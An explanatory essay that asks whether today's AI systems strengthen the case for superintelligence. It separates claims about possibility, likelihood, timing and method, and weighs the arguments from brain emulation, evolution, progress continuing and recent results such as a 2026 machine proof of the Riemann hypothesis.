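# Do today's AI systems strengthen the case for superintelligence?

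## Superintelligence, today's AI and the four claims in dispute

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the most capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some people who expect it say the best reason to expect it is today's AI models, which write software and prove theorems. Others say the case for it was complete before these models existed, because human brains show that intelligence is possible and progress in AI shows no sign of stopping.

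Some people also doubt that anyone has made the case at all. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complains that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explains at length why superintelligent machines would be dangerous but skips the question of how anyone would build one. Newport compares this to giving a bioethics conference talk about fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining how to clone a dinosaur. He says that after ChatGPT's release, people in Yudkowsky's circles went from asking what would happen *if* superintelligence came to asking what would happen *when* it did, without giving an argument for the change. A reader who described himself as a safety researcher replied under the post that the argument had existed all along. He wrote that brains work by algorithms, not magic, and that the same algorithms could run much faster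 and at much larger scale on computer chips.

### What the words mean

The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected such a machine to design even better machines.

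The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, drew finer distinctions. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his other name for superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Nobody has a way to measure that gap, and the mouse comparison only conveys roughly how large it is. A machine slightly better than the best human at everything would be AI+ but far short of AI++. Chalmers judged intelligence by behaviour alone, so his definitions apply whether or not such a machine would be conscious.

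Human-level AI, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), can do nearly any cognitive task as well as a human, but definitions of the human standard vary. Chalmers had the average person in mind. The research group AI Impacts (2022) asks for systems that together match humans at virtually all tasks, and acknowledges that no single human brain would meet this standard, since no one matches everyone else at every task. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that AI has already reached human level.

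It is hard to say whether an AI system has reached human level, partly because people and machines have different strengths. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) imagine settling the question with a score, by listing every kind of cognitive task, deciding how much each should count, testing the system on all of them and adding up the results. They argue that for any such scheme, another that is about equally sensible weights the tasks differently and gives a very different answer. If that is right, two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it has reached human level.

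This problem is smaller for superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, requires an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Such a system would outperform humans under almost any weighting of the tasks. "Greatly" is vague, but the breadth requirement is clear enough to rule out systems that exceed humans in only a few domains.

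This definition rules out a widely discussed claim from November 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Elon Musk said this showed that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there was still no car able to drive itself everywhere, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, and no robot close to an eight-year-old. Other users objected that self-driving cars already carry paying customers. That weakens LeCun's example but doesn't support Musk's inference, because the proof is a superhuman result in one domain and the definition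 requires superhuman performance in nearly all of them.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

"Superintelligence is coming" can mean at least four things:

1. Superintelligence is possible: nothing in physics or in the nature of intelligence forbids it.
2. Someone will build it.
3. It will come soon, say within about twenty years.
4. It will come from today's methods, or from fairly direct extensions of them.

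If superintelligence will come soon, then someone will build it, and if someone will build it, it is possible. So nobody can consistently be more confident that it is coming soon than that it is possible. These implications don't hold in reverse, so a person can be nearly certain that superintelligence is possible and still think it is centuries away. The claim about today's methods also requires that someone will build it, but leaves the date open because current methods might get there slowly.

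The same fact can bear heavily on one of these claims and hardly at all on another. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, bears on "soon" because it came early. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters a week before still expected a proof around 2035. The proof also bears on "today's methods", because those methods produced Claude. But it has little bearing on whether superintelligence is possible. That claim specifies no date or method, and a machine might prove the Riemann hypothesis even if intelligence had a ceiling a little above the best human mathematicians.

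Even on the claim that superintelligence will come soon, people read the proof very differently. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, concluded that a lack of raw intelligence no longer limits models in other fields and that they will shortly automate their own improvement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes that reading seriously but also considers another, that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding, in which case models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

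A worldwide ban on superintelligence, if enforced, would make it less likely that anyone builds it, and much less likely that anyone builds it soon, but would not change whether it is possible. Chalmers allowed for this by arguing only that superintelligence will come absent "defeaters", his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples were disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

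Chalmers also accepted some of the claims without committing to the others. In 2010 he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades, and he thought no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. By "before long" he meant within centuries, which he called conservative compared with other forecasts. He had reason to be careful. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky had predicted in 1996 a runaway increase in machine intelligence by 2021. Both dates have passed. This is evidence that the forecasters were poor judges of timing, and some evidence that the problem is harder than they thought, but it is hardly evidence that superintelligence is impossible.

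Once the claims are separated, Newport and his critic disagree about less than it first seems. The critic agreed that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are not on the path to superintelligence, and that superintelligence is not coming in the next five years. He thought a 50% chance within twenty years was a reasonable guess, because that is ample time for researchers to invent and develop several new kinds of AI. He wanted Newport to state plainly which claim he was denying, since arguing that superintelligence is impossible is different from arguing that it is surely more than twenty years away. The Tyrannosaurus comparison works best against people who say that superintelligence is close but cannot say how anyone will get there.

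Few people who work on AI safety expect superintelligence to come from something other than LLMs. Steven Byrnes, who defends this view in *Foom & Doom 1*, guesses that more than 95 percent of people in the field treat LLMs as a point on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence.

### How developers make today's systems

Most of the evidence in dispute comes from LLMs. An LLM is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units arranged in layers and loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this across an enormous number of examples. Developers don't write the resulting abilities in by hand, so they have to test a finished model to find out what it can do. Good expected a similar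 design in 1965, when he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

The first stage of training, pre-training, teaches the network to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, states that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic lists the training data for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, as public internet text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is material that other models generated. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for a sister model, Claude Opus 5, gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens, each a word or a piece of one.

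A network that only predicts text does not make a good assistant, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs they want and penalise the rest. Sometimes the reward is based on human ratings. People choose the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Sometimes a program gives the reward, by running the model's code or checking its solution to a mathematical problem. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or more plainly, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. It does not require human ratings, but it only works on tasks with answers a program can check. Mathematics is close to ideal for this. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, and independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers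 by the next day.

Developers also train models to reason at length before answering. These models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which uses more computing power on each question. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and explained why it fitted. A reasoning model considered a pencil and a candle before settling on a coffee bean. The report finds that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from this extra computation and the later stages of training, and less from making models larger.

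Finally, developers run many of these models as agents. They connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer, and add software that lets it plan, act, check the result and try again until it reaches the user's goal. When someone reports that "AI" completed a long piece of work, it was usually this whole system that did it, not the model alone. The claim about today's methods covers the whole system too.

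### Not needing evidence and learning nothing from it

How far a fact should change someone's mind about a claim depends on the prior and the likelihood ratio. The prior is the probability they give the claim before taking the fact into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the fact is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a woman wakes up in the dry season and thinks there is about a one in ten chance that it rained overnight. This is her prior. She then looks outside and sees that the street is wet. That happens after almost every rainy night, but also after about one dry night in ten, when a cleaning truck has come past. A wet street is therefore about ten times as probable if it rained, so she should now think rain much more likely than she did before. If the truck came every night, a wet street would be equally probable whether or not it rained, and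 she would learn nothing by looking.

Now suppose instead that she lay awake for an hour listening to rain on the roof. She does not need the wet street to know that it rained. Yet the street is still evidence of rain. It changes her mind very little, because she was nearly certain already and there was hardly any room left to move. (At complete certainty there would be none. Good, who was himself a statistician of this school, gave the existence of God a small positive probability for that reason, according to Gizmodo: had he put it at zero, no evidence could ever have taught him otherwise.)

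"The case does not need this evidence" describes the woman who heard the rain, while "this evidence adds nothing" describes the street with a nightly truck. People who argue about superintelligence often confuse the two claims. One person says that brains were enough to establish the case long before ChatGPT, and a listener concludes that today's models are irrelevant. Another cites the models, and a listener concludes that the whole case rests on them and collapses if LLMs stall. Newport's critic reported meeting many people who reason in this second way.

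Neither inference is sound. In August 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, AI Impacts judged that superhuman AI was very likely to arrive eventually, and its argument started from brains. A person can accept that argument and still learn a great deal from what has happened since. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take roughly this position in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain that they wrote the book to warn about superintelligence, and that they discuss LLMs because LLMs are the approach that is currently working.

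Whether evidence from today's AI systems is needed also depends on which of the four claims is in dispute. The existence of brains may well have already convinced someone that superintelligence is possible. But it doesn't show when superintelligence will arrive or favour any particular method of building AI, so anyone who argues that superintelligence will come soon, or will come from LLMs, has to look at what AI systems do and how fast they are changing.

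The case for superintelligence includes three arguments. The feasibility argument is that superintelligence is possible because brains are physical and evolution produced them without foresight. The persistence argument is that AI will eventually pass human level if progress continues, whatever its speed. The argument from current systems is that what AI can already do is evidence that far more capable AI will come.

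## The argument that brains show it is possible

The reader who told Newport that brains work by algorithms gave a short version of the feasibility argument. In 2010 Chalmers set out two longer versions, one about copying a brain and one about evolution. He numbered the premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Both versions conclude that there will be human-level AI, but the case for superintelligence needs further argument.

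### Copying a brain

The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Within centuries, people will be able to emulate that machine.
3. An emulated brain would be human-level AI.

For Chalmers, emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough that the simulation behaves roughly as the brain does. If all three premises are true, there will be human-level AI within centuries, unless a disaster or a deliberate choice prevents it.

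Chalmers defined a machine as a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be a machine, and he saw no reason to make an exception for the brain. He supported the second premise by arguing that a computer can simulate physical processes to any degree of accuracy, and so can simulate anything made up of them. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because he judged intelligence by behaviour.

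Several critics have denied that a computer could match a brain. The philosopher J. R. Lucas based his 1961 argument on Gödel's theorem, which states that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Lucas thought that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and concluded that no machine is their equal. The physicist Roger Penrose agreed that the mind is not an algorithm, and suggested that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people don't think by applying rules to symbols.

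Chalmers thinks these arguments fail, but he adds that the conclusion would hold even if they succeeded, because AI does not have to run on an ordinary computer. If brains rely on an unusual quantum process, engineers could try to build a device that uses it too. That might take a very long time, so Penrose's view would still be a reason to doubt that human-level AI will come soon. Dreyfus's view has turned out to be less of an obstacle, because he allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units. Today's AI systems are roughly that kind of network.

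The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block raised a different objection, that even a perfect emulation might have no mind, because it could produce all the right behaviour without understanding anything. Chalmers disagrees, but he sets the issue aside for this argument because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood or felt anything.

Dualism, the view that the mind is partly nonphysical, is harder to dismiss. If the nonphysical part changes what the brain does, a simulation of the physical part would behave differently from a person. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this stronger kind, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. It requires that neurons sometimes fire when their physical causes would not have made them fire, and nobody has observed that.

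In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers also answered people who accepted that the brain is physical but thought an emulation would leave something out. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield worried that it would lack understanding, and others worried that it would lack a body or a culture. He replied that if a body and a culture are necessary, engineers can supply them by putting the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems or by simulating its surroundings. To critics who thought the brain too complex to copy, he offered a rough timetable: one century to simulate cells and their connections well, another for whatever internal structure that simulation misses, and a third for the body and its environment. He admitted that these guesses were not science. Someone who rejects the timetable can still accept that emulation is possible.

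### What evolution's success shows

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, so people can probably do it within centuries. Evolution has no foresight and keeps whichever random variations reproduce well, so engineers who know what they are looking for should be much faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, trace the idea back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who drew a comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Byrnes also uses the brain as an existence proof, specifically for AI that works differently from LLMs.

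Engineers could rerun evolution inside a computer, or they could take its success at producing intelligence as a sign that the problem is not very hard and solve it by other means.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution. They started with about 10^19 living insects, each with the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied the total of 10^24 neurons by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes anywhere from a few operations per second in the crudest models to around ten billion in the most detailed. They concluded that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would require between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). The inputs they list put the low end nearer 10^34, but this makes little difference, because the fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, reached only 10^16.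 Computer speed was then growing tenfold about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply it by about 10^15, barely enough to reach the bottom of the published range.

A deliberate search for intelligence could need far less computation than evolution, which was not directed at producing it. Much of evolution went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but saw no good way to tell which. They doubted that the reduction would be large enough to make rerunning evolution practical.

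The remaining argument is that evolution's success suggests the problem is not very hard, and they found a serious weakness in it. They compared two hypotheses. If intelligence is "non-hard", many simple algorithms produce it, small improvements lead smoothly from primitive nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. If it is "hard", workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life gets there. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. They would find intelligent ancestors in their past on either hypothesis, so finding them seems to give no evidence about which is true. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence is limited to cases where someone exists to observe it.

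The selection effect casts doubt on the inference that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, engineers can too. It doesn't weaken the claim that such intelligence is physically possible, since humans exist, however lucky their evolution was. It doesn't weaken the emulation argument either, because someone who copies a brain doesn't have to repeat the luck that produced it.

How much it threatens that inference depends on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

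Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 percent chance of it if the coin landed tails, so seeing a number from one to ten should make you about 99 percent confident of heads. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is already evidence for tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people you might have been. Seeing your room number cancels that advantage and leaves you at even odds.

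The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. If people are a random pick from all evolved intelligent beings, they learn nothing about this from having evolved, because every such being did. Under the self-indication assumption, their existence favours hypotheses with more observers, and so favours the hypothesis that intelligence isn't hard to evolve by a factor of about 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who reasons this way should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't hard, even if all the other evidence made it a trillion trillion times as probable that it is. The same assumption also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but someone who finds these consequences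 absurd will want evidence from biology.

Some of that evidence is not subject to the selection effect. Humans had to have intelligent ancestors, but human existence did not require octopuses to be clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses separately evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows did much the same in a lineage that split from the human one about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

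So getting from a worm to a crow probably did not take extraordinary luck, but an earlier or later step might have. All these animals inherited nervous systems that, according to Shulman and Bostrom, evolved only once, and those systems might have had some rare feature that let intelligence grow. The step from a crow to a human might also be very hard. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because humans helped wipe out their closest relatives and now occupy the niche that a second such species would need.

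In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans took roughly half the Sun's lifetime to appear. He saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, humans should have appeared much earlier, so he inferred that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts and that humans were lucky. He attributed the delay to one or two "hard steps", each normally taking longer than the time available.

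The economist Robin Hanson developed this with a comparison in which many people each have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Even if one of the locks would take a million years on average, those who succeed will report opening it in twenty minutes or less, so their times won't reveal which of the hard locks was hardest. But if they had much of the hour left over, there were probably not many hard locks. Earth has about a billion habitable years left, and Hanson calculated that if there had been seven hard steps, only 21 percent of the planets that succeeded would have done so this early. The same model allows at most one hard step in the six million years since human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

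More recently, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenged Carter's reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, proposing that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, the early Earth could not support complex cells, animals or humans, and each appeared once conditions allowed it. Humans would then have come late because the planet took billions of years to become suitable, which is the kind of reason for delay that Carter could not think of. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted him.

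Much of this dispute may not matter for AI, because if the hard step was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can skip it. A hard step in the evolution of brains would matter more, but crows, octopuses and the short time since humans and chimpanzees diverged give some reassurance there. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the self-indication assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument, while the self-sampling assumption gives a mixed picture and "perhaps moderate support". Chalmers accepted that their objection raised real doubts, and in 2012 he made the evolutionary argument secondary to the argument from brain emulation.

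### What machines built by engineers add

A working machine is a different sort of evidence from a human brain, because people would be here to see the results of AI research even if none of it had worked. *Evolution in the Multiverse*, a paper from 2000, comes close to making this point about artificial life (populations of programs that copy themselves and compete). It points out that an evolutionary process independent of Earth's need not produce intelligent beings. An experiment at the time was testing whether such programs could make the leap that single cells made in becoming multicellular, and success would have shown something about how hard that leap is.

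The same reasoning applies to neural networks. Suppose a woman thinks workable algorithms for intelligence are equally likely to be extremely rare or fairly common. She guesses that engineers had a 1 in 100 chance of finding, by 2026, a method that yields machines able to write software and prove theorems if such algorithms are extremely rare, and a 1 in 4 chance if they are fairly common. The likelihood ratio is 25, so she should now be about 96 percent confident that they are fairly common. Her numbers are invented, and another person could reasonably choose a ratio of 5. But even a ratio of 5 is stronger evidence than her own existence, which has a ratio of exactly one on the self-sampling assumption.

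A milder selection effect remains, because people hear mostly about the AI methods that worked and less about the many that researchers tried without success. But even a million failed attempts would be far fewer than 10^1000 planets where intelligence didn't evolve.

The harder problem is that today's systems may not have the kind of intelligence at issue. Shulman and Bostrom raised this worry about animals, using chess programs as their example. These programs beat every human at chess, yet nobody could turn their algorithms into general intelligence. If LLMs are similar, engineers have found good algorithms for mathematics and coding but may still be far from one for everything else. The woman's calculation assumed that "extremely rare" meant rare from the start. Someone could instead hold that the early steps are easy and the next one is nearly impossible. That hypothesis predicts the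 systems of 2026, so their existence is no evidence against it.

Like crows and octopuses, today's AI systems rule out some ways in which intelligence could be hard to produce and leave others open. They also have some abilities that crows lack, such as writing software. A doubter who accepts them as evidence must now place the nearly impossible step somewhere between proving theorems and general intelligence. That is a narrower range than in 2010, so the doubter needs a more specific belief. Such a step could still exist, though, and nobody knows how wide the remaining gap is.

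An LLM learns from trillions of words that humans wrote, so it did not have to discover language, arithmetic or logic from nothing. Its success shows that intelligence is easy to acquire from a species that already has it, which is weaker than showing that intelligence is easy to discover without that help. The difference hardly matters for engineers, since they will always have human writing to train on. It matters more for anyone inferring that machines can go beyond what humans have written down. *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a case without this weakness. The program AlphaGo Zero began with no knowledge of how people play the board game Go, and within three days it was far better than any human. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this is evidence about a very narrow kind of ability.

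Today's systems also bear on the older objections. Lucas and Penrose took mathematics as the clearest case of something minds can do and machines cannot. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it much harder to believe that great mathematics requires whatever Lucas and Penrose thought machines lacked. It does not refute the formal part of their argument, which concerns statements that a given system can never prove.

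### Why human level is unlikely to be the limit

An emulated brain would only be as intelligent as the person it copied. Superintelligence also requires that intelligence far above the human level be possible. Chalmers mentions that humans may already be as intelligent as anything can be, or that there may be no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. He finds both unlikely, mainly because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had only recently reached the upper limit. Humans are presumably not far above the minimum intelligence that a civilisation needs, since they built one soon after they became able to. Even Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who rejected much of Chalmers's case, agreed that it would be surprising if that minimum were also the maximum.

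The physical limits on brains support their view. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, calculate from the size of nerve fibres and blood vessels that a human brain can be at most 10 to 20 centimetres across, about its current size. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that adding neurons or speeding up their signals would soon run into limits too, because neurons communicate through noisy chemical exchanges. MIRI adds that the birth canal limits brain size, because it can't widen much before it interferes with walking upright. None of these limits applies to a data centre, where engineers can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

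Speed is the most dramatic difference. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. That makes the transistor at least ten million times as fast. The piece then supposes that a machine needs a thousand switches in sequence to do the work of a single firing. Such a machine would still think 10,000 times as fast as a person, getting through about 27 years of thought in a day. This is an estimate of what physics permits, and it doesn't account for how many transistors the machine would need or how much power they would use. MIRI acknowledges that computers are currently far less energy efficient than brains.

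Thinking faster is different from thinking better, since a dog whose brain ran 10,000 times as fast would still not understand algebra. Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence for this reason, and he admitted in his 2012 reply that he had no conclusive argument that superintelligence is possible. But he thought that speed and numbers alone could come close to it. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did over five years in the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. He thought such a being would be at least as far above us as we are above a dog, though perhaps not as far as we are above a mouse.

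AI systems are easier to multiply than human experts. Training a human expert takes decades, and the next one has to start from the beginning. A developer that has trained one AI system can make another by copying a file. The copies don't need sleep, and they could in principle share what each has learned.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks none of this would let machines understand things that people never could. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes him arguing that brains and computers are both universal, meaning that with enough time and memory each can carry out any computation the other can. If a machine's advantage is only speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers of their own, as they once did with pencil and paper. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast challenged him on whether people really can extend their memory and speed like that. Deutsch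 may be right that people could eventually understand anything a superintelligence could, but superintelligence is a matter of performance. A person with a pencil could in principle do every calculation that a weather model does, but could not finish tomorrow's forecast in a lifetime.

Other critics question whether the idea of superintelligence makes sense. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight Columbia essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents AI as a technology like others, with limits on how fast it can develop and spread. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, attributes to them the view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". The term would be meaningless if it implied a single scale on which machines rank above humans. It implies no such scale if it means outperforming the best humans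 at nearly every cognitive task, since each task can have its own measure.

A better reason for doubt is that some tasks leave little room for improvement. If an election depends on thousands of small accidents, a superintelligence might forecast it only slightly better than a good human forecaster. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that prediction has such limits but finds that they place no meaningful upper bound on what AI could do overall. Still, because of these limits, even a superintelligence might not be *far* better than people at every task.

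### How much rests on these arguments alone

Some people who believe that human-level AI is possible rely entirely on these arguments. The clearest example is Deutsch, who considers AGI inevitable because the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical system, including a brain. Yet in a 2012 essay quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he wrote that the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades. The summary of the talk with Deutsch and Siskin in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* says that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. More capable models therefore give Deutsch no further reason to believe that AGI is possible.

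Someone less sure of the physics than Deutsch can still be highly confident, without evidence from today's AI systems, that something close to superintelligence is possible. If the brain is physical, people can in principle copy it, run the copy much faster and make thousands more. This argument doesn't depend on LLMs or on how much luck evolution needed to produce the brain. A person who finds it convincing might have been 95 percent confident of the conclusion in 2010, and the systems of 2026 could add at most a few percentage points.

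What doubters can learn from today's AI systems depends on the reason for their doubt. Someone who thinks the brain is physical but that evolution was incredibly lucky already accepts that intelligence is possible, but doubts that anyone will find a way to build it. The systems of 2026 should considerably reduce that doubt. A dualist may reject the first premise of the emulation argument. For him, a machine that does difficult intellectual work is better evidence than any fact about brains, because the machine can do that work whether or not the human mind is physical. He can still say that the machine lacks whatever the nonphysical part of the mind contributes, but he then has to name a task that requires it, and engineers can try to build a machine that does that task.

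Brains show only that human-level intelligence is possible, so they don't answer someone who doubts that anything could be much more intelligent than a human. Fields where machines have already surpassed people are more relevant to that doubt. According to MIRI, Go programs took about a year to go from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Human ability was clearly not the limit in Go, but Go is one game. The same thing would have to happen in many unrelated fields before the doubter could conclude that human ability is not the limit in most of them.

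## The argument that progress will continue

The existence of brains may show that superintelligence is possible, but not that anyone will build it. The persistence argument is meant to show that someone will. The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016) gave its best-known popular version in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a TED talk with more than six million views.

Harris asked his audience to imagine two doors. Behind one, people permanently stop improving their computers and software. He thought only something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact could bring that about, because intelligence and automation are so valuable. Behind the other, people keep improving their machines year after year, and at some point they build machines smarter than themselves. Anyone who doubts that this will happen, he said, must reject one of three assumptions:

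1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Humans are not at the peak of possible intelligence, or anywhere near it.

The feasibility argument already covers the physical basis of intelligence and the room for intelligence above the human level. Harris added that people will keep making progress, and that the speed doesn't matter. He said that "we just need to keep going" and that the conclusion does not require exponential progress or the continuation of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

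If he is right, the conclusion stands even if forecasters get every date wrong. He made this argument against AI researchers who told people not to worry because superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away. He said that a distant date does not show that superintelligence won't come, and that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build it safely.

### What "just keep going" leaves out

A machine can improve forever without reaching human level, so Harris's claim that any progress is enough is false if taken literally. Suppose a machine gets 10 percent better one year, 5 percent better the next, and 2.5 percent better the year after, with the gain continuing to halve each year. It never becomes more than about 21 percent better than it was at the start. If human level is further away than that, the machine never gets there. Chalmers used the same series of gains to describe how progress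 might fade after machines pass human level, but it could just as well fade before.

Any particular way of building AI may have a ceiling below human level. Harris could reply that brains rule out such a ceiling, but they show only that human-level intelligence is physically possible. Chalmers described the history of AI as a series of methods whose pioneers made optimistic predictions and were then disappointed. Many of those predictions were reasonable at the time, which he took as a reason for caution.

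The persistence argument is more plausible as a claim about a succession of methods than about any single one. On this version, when one method levels off, researchers look for another, until they find one that reaches human level. Brains give some reason to expect this to work, since they show that at least one design can reach that level, but they don't show how many methods will fail first.

Progress must also be towards general intelligence. Pocket calculators have become faster and cheaper for decades without getting any closer to writing a letter. Harris assumes that improvements at particular tasks add up to general intelligence when he speaks of machines that show "more and more intelligent behavior". Deutsch denies this when he says that progress in AI is not progress towards AGI. His view was easy to defend in 2016, when the most impressive AI systems were programs for single tasks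 such as playing Go. It is harder now that one model can write software, prove theorems and draft a contract, though a critic can still say that all these skills come from the wrong kind of AI.

The remaining hidden premise is that nothing stops the work. Chalmers divided his defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are cases where people could build more intelligent machines but don't want to, or where someone prevents them. Harris's examples of what might be behind the first door were nearly all disasters, and he said there was "no brake to pull". Chalmers thought that if anything stopped superintelligence, it would most likely be a motivational defeater.

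But he was not confident that prevention would last. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to block such research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to succeed first. That is a reason to expect a race, but it does not show that a race is unavoidable, since rival governments sometimes agree to limits that none would accept alone.

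A halt in AI progress would have to be permanent to disprove the claim that someone will eventually build superintelligence. A treaty that held for fifty years, or a long period in which investors lost interest, would only delay superintelligence. But such a delay could easily prove wrong the claim that it will come soon.

Progress could also stop in a way that fits neither of Harris's doors. Each improvement might cost more than the last, until the next one was no longer worth buying. Progress would then end without a ban or the destruction of civilisation, even though people still valued intelligence. Chalmers pointed out that most feedback loops in nature die out because resources run short, although he expected the available energy to be enough for many generations of machines beyond human level.

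Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't establish when superintelligence will arrive. Chalmers wrote of centuries, which Prinz (2013) took to mean that superintelligence would not arrive in the lifetime of anyone alive today. Someone could accept everything Harris said and still agree with Prinz about the timing.

### What 65 years of failure imply

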